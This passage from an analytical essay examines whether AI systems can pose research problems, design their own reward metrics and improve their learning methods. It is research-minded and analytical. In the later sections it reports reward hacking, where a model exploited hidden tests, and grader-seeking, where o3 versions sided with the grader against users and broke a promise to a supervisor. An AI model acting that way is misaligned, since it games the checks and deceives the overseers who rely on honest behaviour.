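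Kaplan also objects that developers could worsen a model's perplexity without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. If it gave Z a probability of zero, a single Z in the test text would make its loss infinite. Finally, Kaplan worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Pachocki had already listed advances outside pretraining as a weakness of his proposal.

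A defender of step 4 could find some support in Kaplan's figures. Mowshowitz concludes from OpenAI's curve that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely after pretraining. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its own capability index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024, around the time laboratories turned to reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic alone has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, each supplying tasks and rewards. Perhaps models improved so much because developers began giving many skills their own scores.

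Whether that is right depends on how far the training carries over to skills that no environment scores. A rise in an overall index isn't enough to show this, because the tests in the index may resemble the training tasks. To find out whether a skill such as choosing good problems has appeared as a by-product, researchers would have to keep it out of the scored tasks and test for it separately. Research has begun on the related question of why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for this, partly to identify the training pressures behind unwanted traits so that developers can address the cause.

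## Can a system be trained to choose and formulate problems?

Models now solve many mathematical problems, so mathematics is the natural place to look for one that has learned to choose good problems. In most of this work, though, people had already posed the problems.

### Who chose the 4,000 problems?

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers written by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company sorted them into 372 groups and said it had given the model about 4,000 problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), 63% of the 372 results are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. About 42% came with a complete proof that a computer can check, and OpenAI soon withdrew three.

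Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) notes that almost every result in OpenAI's release came from a single AI agent working from a single prompt. OpenAI supplied the problems, which mathematicians had left open, so the release is strong evidence about solving problems but weak evidence about choosing them.

AI systems change what choosing a problem involves. A mathematician who may spend years on a problem has to guess in advance whether it can be solved. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result in the release took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation, which Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If failures cost the same as successes, trying all 4,000 problems would cost between $400,000 and $4 million. At that price a laboratory can find out which problems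 are solvable by trying them, although this doesn't show which ones were worth solving.

The model also formulated some questions itself. When it settled only a special case, it presumably chose a narrower question that was still worth answering, since it was given one prompt per problem. Its work on Hilbert's tenth problem is a clearer example. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can tell, for every equation built from integers, unknowns, addition and multiplication, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The version for fractions stayed open. One route was to find a certain kind of formula that picks out the whole numbers from among the fractions, because the 1970 result would then carry over, but nobody could find one. The model's 62-page proof does not use such a formula. In Roitblat's terms, the model found a different representation of a problem that people had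 set.

In The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that he tries to solve a problem as part of a wider programme, but that "these models don't have broader agendas". The Poincaré conjecture, a claim about three-dimensional shapes, shows how such an agenda can help solve a problem. William Thurston placed it inside a much broader conjecture about all such shapes, and Richard Hamilton introduced a way of smoothing shapes that might prove it. Grigori Perelman's proof relied on both. If only finished proofs had been scored, Thurston and Hamilton would have received no credit for the Poincaré conjecture before Perelman finished.

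### Questions that programs have posed

Programs posed questions that experts cared about long before language models existed. In the 1980s, the mathematician Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote Graffiti, a program that proposed conjectures about graphs, which are networks of points and links. One conjecture was that the average distance between two points in a connected graph never exceeds the size of the largest set of points with no links among them. Fan Chung published a proof in 1988.

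Later versions of Graffiti kept a conjecture only if no graph in the program's memory violated it and it gave a tighter bound for at least one of those graphs than every conjecture already on the list. A computer can apply this test without a derivative or a person. The test removes conjectures that are known to be false or that add nothing, but it doesn't measure whether the rest are worth caring about. Fajtlowicz circulated the surviving conjectures, and mathematicians chose among them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) notes that, because people supervised this kind of work, a sceptic can still say that people made the conjectures and used AI as a tool.

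Newer systems have similar filters. *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026) describes a system that prompts a language model for new theorem statements, checks their syntax and throws out any that standard proof tools can prove automatically. This filter removes trivial statements but lets through difficult ones that are pointless. The paper's own system, HypothesiX, looks for conjectures that reveal a concrete structure and are important enough "to spark new research". Only later research can show whether a conjecture was that important.

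*MECA* (2026) tests a question-posing system by giving it source material related to a published paper, but not the paper itself, and checking whether it arrives at the paper's conclusion. This gives a usable score for something close to posing a good question. The test is easier than research, though, because somebody who knew the conclusion selected the material. The system also constructed 100 "semi-open" problems from published work and existing open problems. As with Graffiti, these are hard to judge because a well-stated unsolved problem may not be one that mathematicians want solved.

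### A model that writes its own exercises

Setting exercises for a student is one kind of problem-posing that a program can score automatically. The exercises need to be hard enough to teach something and easy enough to do, and the program can measure that by letting the student try them.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single language model to play both parts. As proposer it writes tasks, and as solver it attempts them. The tasks concern short Python programs. In a deduction task, the solver sees a program and an input and predicts the output. In an abduction task, it sees the program and the output and finds an input. In an induction task, it works out the program from inputs and outputs. For a deduction task, one round goes like this:

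1. The proposer sees a few earlier tasks, with an instruction to write something different, and writes a program and an input.
2. Python runs the program. If it works, its output becomes the correct answer. If it doesn't, the proposer gets a penalty.
3. The solver attempts the task several times, and its success rate determines the proposer's reward.
4. The solver gets 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for one in the wrong format.
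5. Reinforcement learning updates the model on both sets of rewards.

The second step removes the need for a person. The proposer doesn't have to supply the answer to its own question, because running the program produces it.

The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, except that it is 0 if the solver always fails or always succeeds. For example, if the solver makes eight attempts, the reward is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875 for one success, 0.5 for four, 0.125 for seven, and 0 for none or eight.

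Zhao and colleagues say that this favours tasks of moderate difficulty, which seems wrong at first, since the highest payment is for a task the solver manages only once. They are right on average, because a very hard task usually produces eight failures and no payment. If p is the solver's true chance of success on each attempt, the proposer's average reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

The first term is the average failure rate. The second removes the cases where all eight attempts fail, which would otherwise score 1.

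| Solver's true chance of success | Proposer's average reward |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 26% | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 |

The best task for the proposer is therefore one that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. With 64 attempts, it would be one that the solver gets right about 6% of the time, so the number of attempts the designer chooses also determines how hard the tasks become.

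The training used only coding exercises, but it raised the average mathematics score of a general 7-billion-parameter model by 10.9 points and that of a version specialised in code by 15.2. Models that other researchers had trained on expert-made coding problems gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics. Zhao and colleagues report an average score across coding and mathematics 1.8 points above that of earlier models trained on human-written questions without worked solutions. Gains increased with model size, from 5.7 points for a code model with 3 billion parameters to 10.2 for one with 7 billion and 13.2 for one with 14 billion.

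The "zero" in the name refers only to the exercises. The models had already been pretrained on an enormous amount of text and code written by people, and people also chose Python, the three types of task and the reward formula. Still, within those limits, training on a score that has no derivative taught the model to pose useful problems, which shows that problem-posing can be trained.

### When the exercises become too similar

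Zhao and colleagues want the proposer's reward to reflect how much the solver will learn from a task, but the formula measures only how often the solver succeeds now. Suppose a program scrambles its input so thoroughly that the solver can only guess which of four outputs it will give. The solver is right a quarter of the time, so the proposer's reward is about 0.65 on average, almost exactly the maximum. The solver learns nothing from the task, so the reward for it will be just as high later in training.

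The reward also contains no term for variety. A proposer that finds one template with the right difficulty can change the numbers and get nearly the same reward each time. The instruction to write something different works against this, but reinforcement learning strengthens whatever was rewarded, and proposers in systems of this type tend to settle on a narrow range of tasks. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, lists loss of diversity and confirmation of the system's own mistakes among the characteristic failures of self-improvement loops.

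One remedy is to reward novelty directly. POET, a system that Rui Wang and colleagues built at Uber in 2019, generates obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker by altering earlier courses. It keeps a new course only if it is neither too hard nor too easy for the existing walkers, and gives priority to the courses least like earlier ones. Each course has its own walker, trained by an evolution strategy, and the system regularly tests whether a walker from one course does better on another than that course's own walker.

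Moving walkers between courses mattered a great deal. POET produced walkers that could complete very hard courses, which the same training method could not solve when it started on them directly. A walker sometimes learned a better way of moving on an unrelated course and then used it on its original course. Nobody could have listed those detours beforehand as steps towards the hard course, much as nobody could have scored the colouring of the chessboard before the proof was finished. The system could still benefit from them because it kept a varied collection of problems.

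POET's designers described each course by a short list of features (gaps, stumps, steps and rough ground), so the system can widen a gap but can't invent a new kind of obstacle, such as a door. Absolute Zero has a far larger space to explore, since a program can express almost any computation, but it poses only problems whose answers Python can compute.

### Judging a proposed direction

Difficulty is only a small part of what makes a research question good. Chen and colleagues split the choice of research directions into judging whether a proposed direction is good and "choosing what deserves evaluation at all". Judging proposals is much easier to turn into training data, because there are many old proposals whose results are known.

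In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained a language model to predict which of two AI research ideas would do better in experiments. The ideas in each pair came from published papers and had the same aim, such as getting round a model's safeguards. After training on 6,000 pairs, the model, which could also search for related papers, chose correctly on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. Off-the-shelf models of the time did no better than chance. On the pairs about language processing, the trained system was right 64.4% of the time and human experts 48.9%.

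That is good evidence that machines can learn part of what people call research taste, and that experts have less of it than they may think. But the system only judged methods, after someone had decided that the goal was worth pursuing and which benchmarks would measure success. Its accuracy on unpublished ideas was 63.6%, which is good enough to help decide what to try first but not to rule anything out.

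The same approach can judge things before anyone has looked at them. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that decides which web pages to download for pretraining by predicting how much each will help. It reached more than 95% of the performance of an ideal selection while downloading 21% of the pages. A page's usefulness for pretraining is easy to measure afterwards, so the program has plenty of data to learn from.

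The importance of a problem is harder to turn into a training signal. One option is to use citations. A trainer could take two papers from the same field and year and reward a model for picking the one that later researchers cited more. Millions of such pairs exist, and they would teach the model which questions researchers in a field tend to cite, including those that are only in fashion. But the pairs contain nothing about questions that nobody pursued, so the model couldn't learn from them to tell a neglected question from a worthless one. Reviewers' scores are available sooner than citations, but reviewers often judge a proposal before anyone knows whether it works.

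In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang tested whether ratings of research ideas hold up once the ideas are carried out. In earlier work, reviewers had rated a language model's ideas as more novel than those of human experts. For the new study, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, and other experts reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas, which closed the gap, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. A judge trained only on the earlier reviews would have learned to favor the model's ideas despite these results.

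Language models make a similar mistake as judges. SoundnessBench tested twelve models on 1,099 research proposals and found an optimism bias. If a judge gives flawed proposals the same high scores as sound ones, a model trained on those scores can't learn to tell them apart. A bias that raised every score equally would do no harm, because subtracting a baseline during training would remove it.

Human judgment is still the usual standard for deciding which problems are important. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) explains that Epoch sorts its open problems into several tiers of significance based on mathematicians' opinions. AI systems already rank problems too, and Leech and colleagues use one such ranking when they report that OpenAI's release covered 90 of the top 500 open problems. Researchers could test whether mathematicians agree with that ranking and train a model on their answers.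 The model would then learn to predict which problems mathematicians consider important, though the mathematicians could be mistaken.

### Producing directions worth judging

A judge can only rank the proposals it receives. If a model almost never proposes the direction that would transform a field, replacing a mediocre judge with a perfect one would hardly help. Training the model on the judge's scores makes good proposals more common, but only those similar to something the model already produces.

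The model therefore needs a score that rewards it for exploring unfamiliar material it can learn from. Rewarding novelty alone isn't enough, because a page of random digits is always new but contains no pattern to learn. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, has proposed a measure called compression progress. By this measure, something is interesting to a learner to the extent that studying it lets the learner describe its data in fewer bits.

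Suppose a learner is given three files of 1,000 bits each. The first is all zeros, which the learner can already describe in a few bits, so it has no progress to make. The second records 1,000 coin tosses, which take 1,000 bits to describe however long the learner studies them. In the third, the last 500 bits repeat the first 500, but the learner hasn't noticed. Once it does, its description shrinks from 1,000 bits to a little over 500. Only the third file is interesting, and it stops being interesting once the learner has found the pattern.

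Rewarding progress fixes the flaw in the scrambled exercise. A solver that guesses among four outputs makes no progress, so the task would earn no reward, whereas Absolute Zero's formula would give it close to the maximum. Rewarding progress also correctly favours colouring the chessboard, which makes the proof far shorter.

To guide the choice of what to study next, however, the score has to be *expected* progress, which the learner must estimate before doing the work. Someone who had never thought of colouring the board would have had little reason to expect a saving from it. A learner can notice which kinds of question have led to progress before, but its estimates will be worst for the most original directions. Compression is also a poor measure of value to anyone else, since a hidden regularity in old telephone directories might save more bits than a finding that a cheap drug prevents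 strokes.

*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) searches for a measure of interestingness instead of fixing one in advance. In its environment, Fermat, a program builds a theory by defining concepts and proving statements about them, and a formula for interestingness guides its next step. A language model writes candidate formulas, and an evolutionary algorithm keeps those that lead the program to more of elementary number theory. These formulas did better than ones written by hand. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* rates Fermat highest of the discovery systems it compares.

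This approach scores a direction by whether it leads to mathematics that people already know and value. That is a sensible start, but a formula that finds prime numbers may reflect only what mattered in one old field. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* mentions a more demanding test, in which a language model is trained only on mathematics up to some date and its discoveries are compared with what people did next. This test could give the model credit for questions it had no chance to copy, but it would still count any good question that mathematicians happened to miss as a failure.

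### Working on a question that has gone stale

Research also requires noticing when a question is no longer worth asking. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their classification of self-improving systems leaves this out. It covers what a system improves and who checks the improvement, but not whether the objective is still the right one. Nearly all the work they survey improves a system against a fixed measure.

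Hilbert's tenth problem shows how this could go wrong. Imagine a loop set up to find the formula that picks out whole numbers from among the fractions. It might have a good score, such as the number of cases its best formula handled, and that score might rise every week. If another proof settled the original problem without such a formula, the score would not change. A mathematician who had wanted the formula only as a step towards that problem would stop, or would ask whether the formula was interesting for some other reason.

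A loop can also drop a question that no longer serves its purpose, if it keeps a record of why it took up each one. The model in OpenAI's release evidently could switch routes because only a proof of the original problem earned credit. The risk of pursuing a question after it stops mattering is greatest for the top-level question, which has no wider goal to check it against. Rewarding compression progress offers partial protection, since the reward stops once a learner has nothing more to learn. But the learner could still pursue a question that keeps yielding small discoveries after everyone has stopped needing them.

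Whether premise 3 holds depends largely on which part of problem formulation is meant. A system's ability to set exercises of the right difficulty can be scored automatically, and Absolute Zero shows that training on this score works. A learned score can predict which of two methods will succeed, and it beat experts in one test. The importance of a question can only be approximated, through opinions and citations, and a model that learns from these can also learn their biases. A direction that nobody has thought of may have no useful score until someone tries it. Even then, there is only one success to train on, and the next may look different.

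## Can a system design the measure of its own success?

Under premise 3, designing metrics for new tasks is another skill that has no objective. People often can't write a formula for what they want, such as a clear summary, but they can usually tell which of two summaries is clearer. A network can learn a metric from those choices by ordinary gradient descent.

### Learning a metric from comparisons

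The metric is a neural network that reads an output and returns a score, r. Its training data are pairs in which a person preferred output a to output b, and the loss for each pair is

−log σ(r(a) − r(b))

The function σ turns the gap between the scores into a predicted probability that the person prefers a, just as it did with wx in the one-parameter classifier. If a scores 0.5 more than b, the predicted probability is about 62% and the loss is about 0.474. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is about −0.378, so gradient descent widens the gap. If the two scores were themselves the parameters, one step with η = 1 would raise r(a) by 0.378 and lower r(b) by the same amount. The predicted probability would then be 78% and the loss 0.251. In a real network the scores share parameters, so one comparison also changes the scores of similar outputs that nobody has compared.

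As with a spam filter, the person's choice is only a label, so it doesn't need a derivative.

The network can also predict comparisons that nobody made. If a scores 0.5 more than b, and b scores 1 more than c, then a scores 1.5 more than c, so the network predicts that 82% of people would prefer a to c. But no set of scores can fit circular preferences, such as a over b, b over c and c over a, because they aren't transitive.

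Engineers use metrics of this kind as the reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People still choose what to compare and make the comparisons, which is expensive. Yang and colleagues add that human feedback may become less informative as models approach human ability, and they want models to take over more of the evaluation.

### Language models that write reward code

In robotics, the real goal is often a yes-or-no test, such as whether a robot hand has turned a cup by 180 degrees. A robot rarely succeeds at first, so researchers write a second reward that gives partial credit. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write this second reward. They cite a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said those rewards were less than optimal.

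GPT-4 received the code of a simulated environment and a description of the task, and wrote 16 reward functions. A reinforcement learning program trained a robot controller on each one, and a fitness function scored the controllers on the task itself. GPT-4 then received the best reward function, with a summary of how each of its terms had changed during training, and wrote 16 more. Each run had five rounds.

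One early draft of the reward added the distance between the robot's fingertips and an object, so the hand would have earned more by keeping its fingers away. A revision replaced this with a term that grows as the fingers get closer. On 24 of 29 tasks, the generated rewards did at least as well as rewards written by experts, and the average improvement across all 29 was 52% on a normalised scale.

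Ma and colleagues took the fitness functions from existing benchmarks, so GPT-4 designed a surrogate for a measure of success that people had already chosen. This is a skilled part of designing a metric, but it doesn't include deciding what counts as success.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that changes the task as it searches for a good reward. The system scored reward functions by how well they taught a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and it put larger and larger obstacles in the robot's path. The final test was jumping, which the search had never scored. All five searches with obstacles produced rewards that taught the robot to jump, compared with three of five without them, and the average test score was 0.365 with obstacles and 0.306 without. People designed the obstacles, and five searches of each kind are too few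 to establish how large the benefit is.

### Graders that improve with the systems they score

Many tasks have no fitness function, so language models increasingly grade the work. Their grades are more useful when a rubric splits the judgement into separate criteria, because the results show what went wrong. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a loop that grades reviews against a rubric and sends the failed criteria to a model, which revises the instructions for writing reviews. The average score rose from 0.58 to 0.74, close to the 0.78 reached with expert-written instructions.

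A fixed grader may become less useful as the work improves, because the remaining mistakes are harder to find. Iacob and colleagues let the grader improve too. They named their system after the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species have to keep adapting because their competitors do.

The system keeps an archive of programs, each containing agents that do a task, evaluators that score the results and a "meta-agent" that edits the code to make new versions. In each stage of the search, one fixed evaluator scores all the work, while the system tests new evaluators on a separate set of examples with known answers, such as papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected. At the end of the stage, the best new evaluator replaces the current one if it does better on those examples. After a replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, because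 scores given under different standards can't be compared fairly.

In programming, where tests already existed, adding an evolving code reviewer raised the share of tasks solved from 75.0% to 82.1%. In paper writing, a panel of four automated reviewers accepted 40.5% of the best agent's papers, compared with 21.8% for an agent developed with a fixed reviewer. Finding the best agent took about five times as much computation as the fixed-reviewer search, but an agent found with about the same amount as that search reached 38.8%. One of the four reviewers came from the new system itself, but without it the acceptance rates were still 42.0% and 25.7% for agents found with similar amounts of computation.

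It is hard to tell how good the papers were. The strictest automated reviewer accepted 5% of the best agent's papers, the most lenient accepted 86%, and no human reviewed any of them. The agents clearly became better at satisfying automated reviewers, but their papers may not have improved.

In tests on mathematical proofs, which system scored higher depended on the graders. The evolving grader wrote its own rubric of milestones and matched human grades more closely than fixed graders did. The agent it guided averaged 4.33 out of 7 on olympiad problems, against 4.07 for a system that people had designed. Without the evolving grader on the panel, the agent averaged 4.03 and the human-designed system 4.08. The agent also earned full marks less often, so there is little evidence that its proofs were better overall.

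Iacob and colleagues also found that a reviewer developed by the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human ones. To correct this, they rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that earlier reviewers had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted AI-written and human papers at similar rates and still agreed with the human decisions 80% of the time. But equal rates are right only if the two sets of papers are equally good, which nobody had checked.

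### What tells you that a new grader is better?

*DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) alternately revised the written instructions of an agent that does tasks and those of an agent that grades them. The revisions used no correct answers. The researchers measured how often the grader preferred whichever of two outputs the benchmark's own evaluator rated higher. That rate rose from 67.9% to 75.0% on financial questions and from 68.4% to 78.5% on professional spreadsheet work. On two other benchmarks it rose by less than a percentage point.

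When Gao and colleagues stopped revising the agent that answered the financial questions, the grader reached only 68.8%. This suggests a grader improves partly by seeing new kinds of mistakes. In another variant, the system went through the tasks in a fixed order instead of returning to those whose scores were changing. The agent's answers still improved, but the grader finished at 62.7%, worse than when it started. The researchers could detect this decline only because they had a separate standard, since the grader's own scores couldn't have revealed it.

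A learned metric therefore shifts the difficulty from measuring the work to measuring the metric. The checking doesn't have to go on forever, because the standard can be much slower and smaller than the metric it checks. Even a few hundred human decisions, too few to score millions of outputs, can help choose between two graders. Iacob and colleagues prove that if every grader's estimated accuracy is within η of its accuracy on the standard, the grader with the highest estimate is at most 2η less accurate on the standard than the best one. If the estimates are off by up to three percentage points, a new grader chosen this way is at most six points worse than the old one. The bound doesn't help if the standard itself measures the wrong thing.

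In *Verify by Doing*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to do without outside labels. For each task, their system revises both an agent's procedures and the checks an evaluator runs on its work. In one example, the evaluator first checked only the labels and headings in a budget spreadsheet. A revised version read the figures in the cells, which made it possible to recalculate the totals.

Revising both the agent and its evaluator raised the pass rate on 600 office tasks to 37.0%, from 22.3% for a single attempt. Choosing the best of six attempts with the original evaluator already gave 31.2%, and revising only the agent gave 35.4%, so the changes to the evaluator added 1.6 points. A search with access to the benchmark's scores reached 42.6%. Lin and colleagues warn that the agent and the evaluator may make the same mistakes. In one case, the evaluator treated a file's timestamp as a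 business date and chose a failed answer.

Even in this system, some parts were fixed. People supplied the task requests and the rules for adopting changes, and a reviewer with fixed instructions compared the old and new evaluators. The researchers then learned from benchmark scores, which the system never saw, that the changes had helped.

### From proof checkers to confidence

Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by how far a system can trust them. The most reliable ones apply to the fewest tasks:

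| Evaluator | What a good score shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Every step of a formal proof is valid | Whether the formal statement means what people intended |
| Tests and other execution | The program works in the cases tried | Errors in all other cases |
| Trained or prompted judge | The work looks good to the judge | Flaws that the judge doesn't recognise |
| The model's own confidence | The answer fits what the model already believes | Whether the belief is true |

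A proof checker works only on statements in a formal language, and tests work only on things a computer can run. A judge can grade almost any text, including an essay or a research proposal, though the proposal judges described earlier were too generous. A model can produce a confidence estimate for any answer.

Chen and colleagues observe that self-improvement has been strongest where the evaluator is most reliable, although they call this a qualitative pattern and not a measured law. They cite an experiment called the Mirror Loop, in which language models criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds with no outside information. The amount of change between rounds fell by 55%, and the models mostly reworded what they had already written. After a single verification step in the third round, the amount of change rose again.

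The ranking depends on what an evaluator examines as well as what kind of evaluator it is. A judge that recalculates a spreadsheet's totals is partly running a test, but one that sees less can be badly misled. In ResearchArena, another study that Chen and colleagues cite, automated reviewers that read only the manuscripts rated the best agent's papers as highly as the average human submission to a leading conference. Reviews that also examined the code and results showed that these ratings were too generous.

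### When the score rises and the quality falls

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. With a learned metric, this can happen even if the metric agrees with every comparison in its training data.

Suppose people compare answers of up to 300 words and always prefer the longer one, because it leaves less out. A network trained on these comparisons may learn that longer is better. Say the true quality is L − L²/6, where L is the length in hundreds of words. Quality rises to 1.5 at 300 words, falls back to 0 at 600 and is about −2.7 at 800, but the learned score keeps rising with length. A model trained on that score improves until its answers reach 300 words, then keeps making them longer even though people like them less.

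Chen and colleagues summarise research by Leo Gao and others, which found that as training pushes a learned reward score up, true quality peaks and then falls. Engineers can limit this overoptimisation by stopping training early, penalising the model for moving far from its starting point, or collecting new comparisons on its latest answers. To know when to stop, they have to measure true quality separately.

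Using a model's own confidence as the reward causes a different problem. Suppose a model answers 100 questions many times each, and an answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the model's most common answer to that question. On 60 questions, the model is right 70% of the time. On the other 40, it gives the same wrong answer 70% of the time and the right one 30% of the time. Its accuracy starts at 54%. Training makes the most common answer to each question more common until the model always gives it, which raises accuracy to 60%. But the model now gets 40 questions wrong every time and no longer produces the occasional right answers that a better evaluator could have rewarded. Chen and colleagues report that Tan and others traced a similar fault in self-rewarding training to excessive rewards for confident mistakes.

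Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the score is calculated. Good tests reduce the opportunities but don't remove them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests.

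### Models that side with their grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied a broader tendency they call reward-seeking, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. This is hard to detect because a model that follows its users' wishes behaves the same as one that follows its grader whenever the grader rewards what users want.

To separate the two, the researchers trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader preferred one style of Python code and users preferred another; in the other, these preferences were reversed. If each copy then wrote code in the style its documents attributed to the grader, the model was siding with the grader. The method mostly gave the right answer on models the researchers had deliberately trained to please a particular party. The exception was a model trained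 to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader showed much less change. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

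In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but then needed that tool to finish its task. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, and the other set reversed this. The table shows how often each version broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
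|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

If the model had been tested only when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, the late version would have looked more honest than the early one. As the other column shows, that result would have revealed little about its behaviour under a different grader. A rising score is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour if the model knows what the grader rewards.

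Training a model to cheat on tests made it shift further towards the grader's preferred style. The average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, and from 2 to 15 for another model, Kimi K2.5. All these results come from particular coding and honesty tests, and the o3 versions were not finished products, so the effect could be larger or smaller in released models.

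### A loop that stopped trusting its own metric

An automated system can sometimes detect that its metric has gone wrong. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) had AI agents improve a 30-billion-parameter language model for a public logic-puzzle competition. In each of four rounds, eight agents started from the same model and training code. One repeated the standard recipe to show how much results varied by chance, and the other seven tried different changes to the data or training. Another agent read the results and rewrote the search plan for the next round.

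The agents had an internal development score, calculated on their own test problems, and a score from the competition's public leaderboard:

| Round | Development score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In round 3, the agents raised the model's score on equation puzzles, its most obvious weakness, from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82, but the leaderboard score hardly moved. When another change gave these puzzles less weight in training, the development score for equations fell but the leaderboard score did not. The system concluded that equations were no longer limiting the model. For round 4, it asked for changes that might lower the development score but raise the leaderboard score, such as rebalancing the types of puzzle in the training data. The final score of 0.86 ranked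 eighth of about 4,000, one point behind the best human entry.

Shi and colleagues call this discovery and not just optimisation, because the system changed what it counted as evidence. It worked out for itself that the two scores had diverged, which puzzles were responsible and what to try next. That goes beyond raising a fixed score, and human researchers need the same skill.

But people had already decided which score to trust. They wrote and checked the starting code, the data pipeline and the evaluation, and the agents always returned to that starting point. They also wrote a "constitution" that the planning agent could read but not change. In it, they made the leaderboard authoritative and told the agent to treat any gap between the two scores as information about the development score, so the system didn't have to decide which score was wrong.

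Other systems add new measurements as they go. *EvoTrainer* (2026) describes an automated training system that extends its own diagnostics when the existing ones can't explain a result. For example, it may start to track how varied the model's attempts are, or how soon a coding agent makes its first edit. No person has to specify each of these metrics in advance. They help explain why a score is changing, but the validation score still measures success.

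Shi and colleagues' experiment had no outside check on its leaderboard. The system read the leaderboard after every round and used it to plan the next, so by the end the leaderboard was a target as well as a measure. The last gain was only 0.01, and the researchers have not repeated the campaign. If the leaderboard had stopped reflecting the model's reasoning ability, the agents would have had no better score to compare it with, and their constitution would still have required them to follow it.

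## Can optimisation discover a new way of learning?

Premise 3 also includes the discovery of new learning paradigms. We can score a way of learning by training a system with it and measuring how well the system performs. This looks harder than scoring a summary or a spreadsheet, because we can't tell whether a way of learning is right or wrong by reading it. Meta-learning uses the trained system's performance as the score for optimising the learning procedure itself.

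### Training the step size

Meta-learning consists of two nested problems. In the inner problem, a learner updates its parameters using some rule. In the outer problem, a search adjusts that rule according to how well the learner performs after these updates.

Take a learner with one parameter, θ (theta), and an inner loss of θ²/2, whose slope is θ. The learner starts at θ = 1 and takes a single step of gradient descent with step size α, which brings it to

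θ = 1 − α

The outer loss is the inner loss after that step, (1 − α)²/2. It changes smoothly with α, and its slope is −(1 − α), which is −0.9 at α = 0.1, so a larger step size would have given a lower loss. If the outer search also uses gradient descent, with a step size of 0.5, its first two updates raise α from 0.1 to 0.55 and then to 0.775. The outer loss falls from 0.405 to 0.101 and then to 0.025.

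An engineer normally picks the step size before training starts. Here it can be trained, by applying the chain rule used in backpropagation to the learner's own update.

The search is moving towards α = 1, which solves this problem in one step. On a steeper problem, the same step size can increase the loss. If the inner loss is 2θ², its slope is 4θ, so a step size of 1 takes the learner from θ = 1 to θ = −3 and raises its loss from 2 to 18. The best step size for that problem is 0.25, and the best for the average loss across both problems is about 0.26. Because a rule tuned on one task can fail on the next, the choice of training tasks matters a great deal in meta-learning.

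The formula also limits what the search can find. Many optimizers use momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, but this search could never find momentum because it has only one number to adjust.

### A rule discovered by gradient descent

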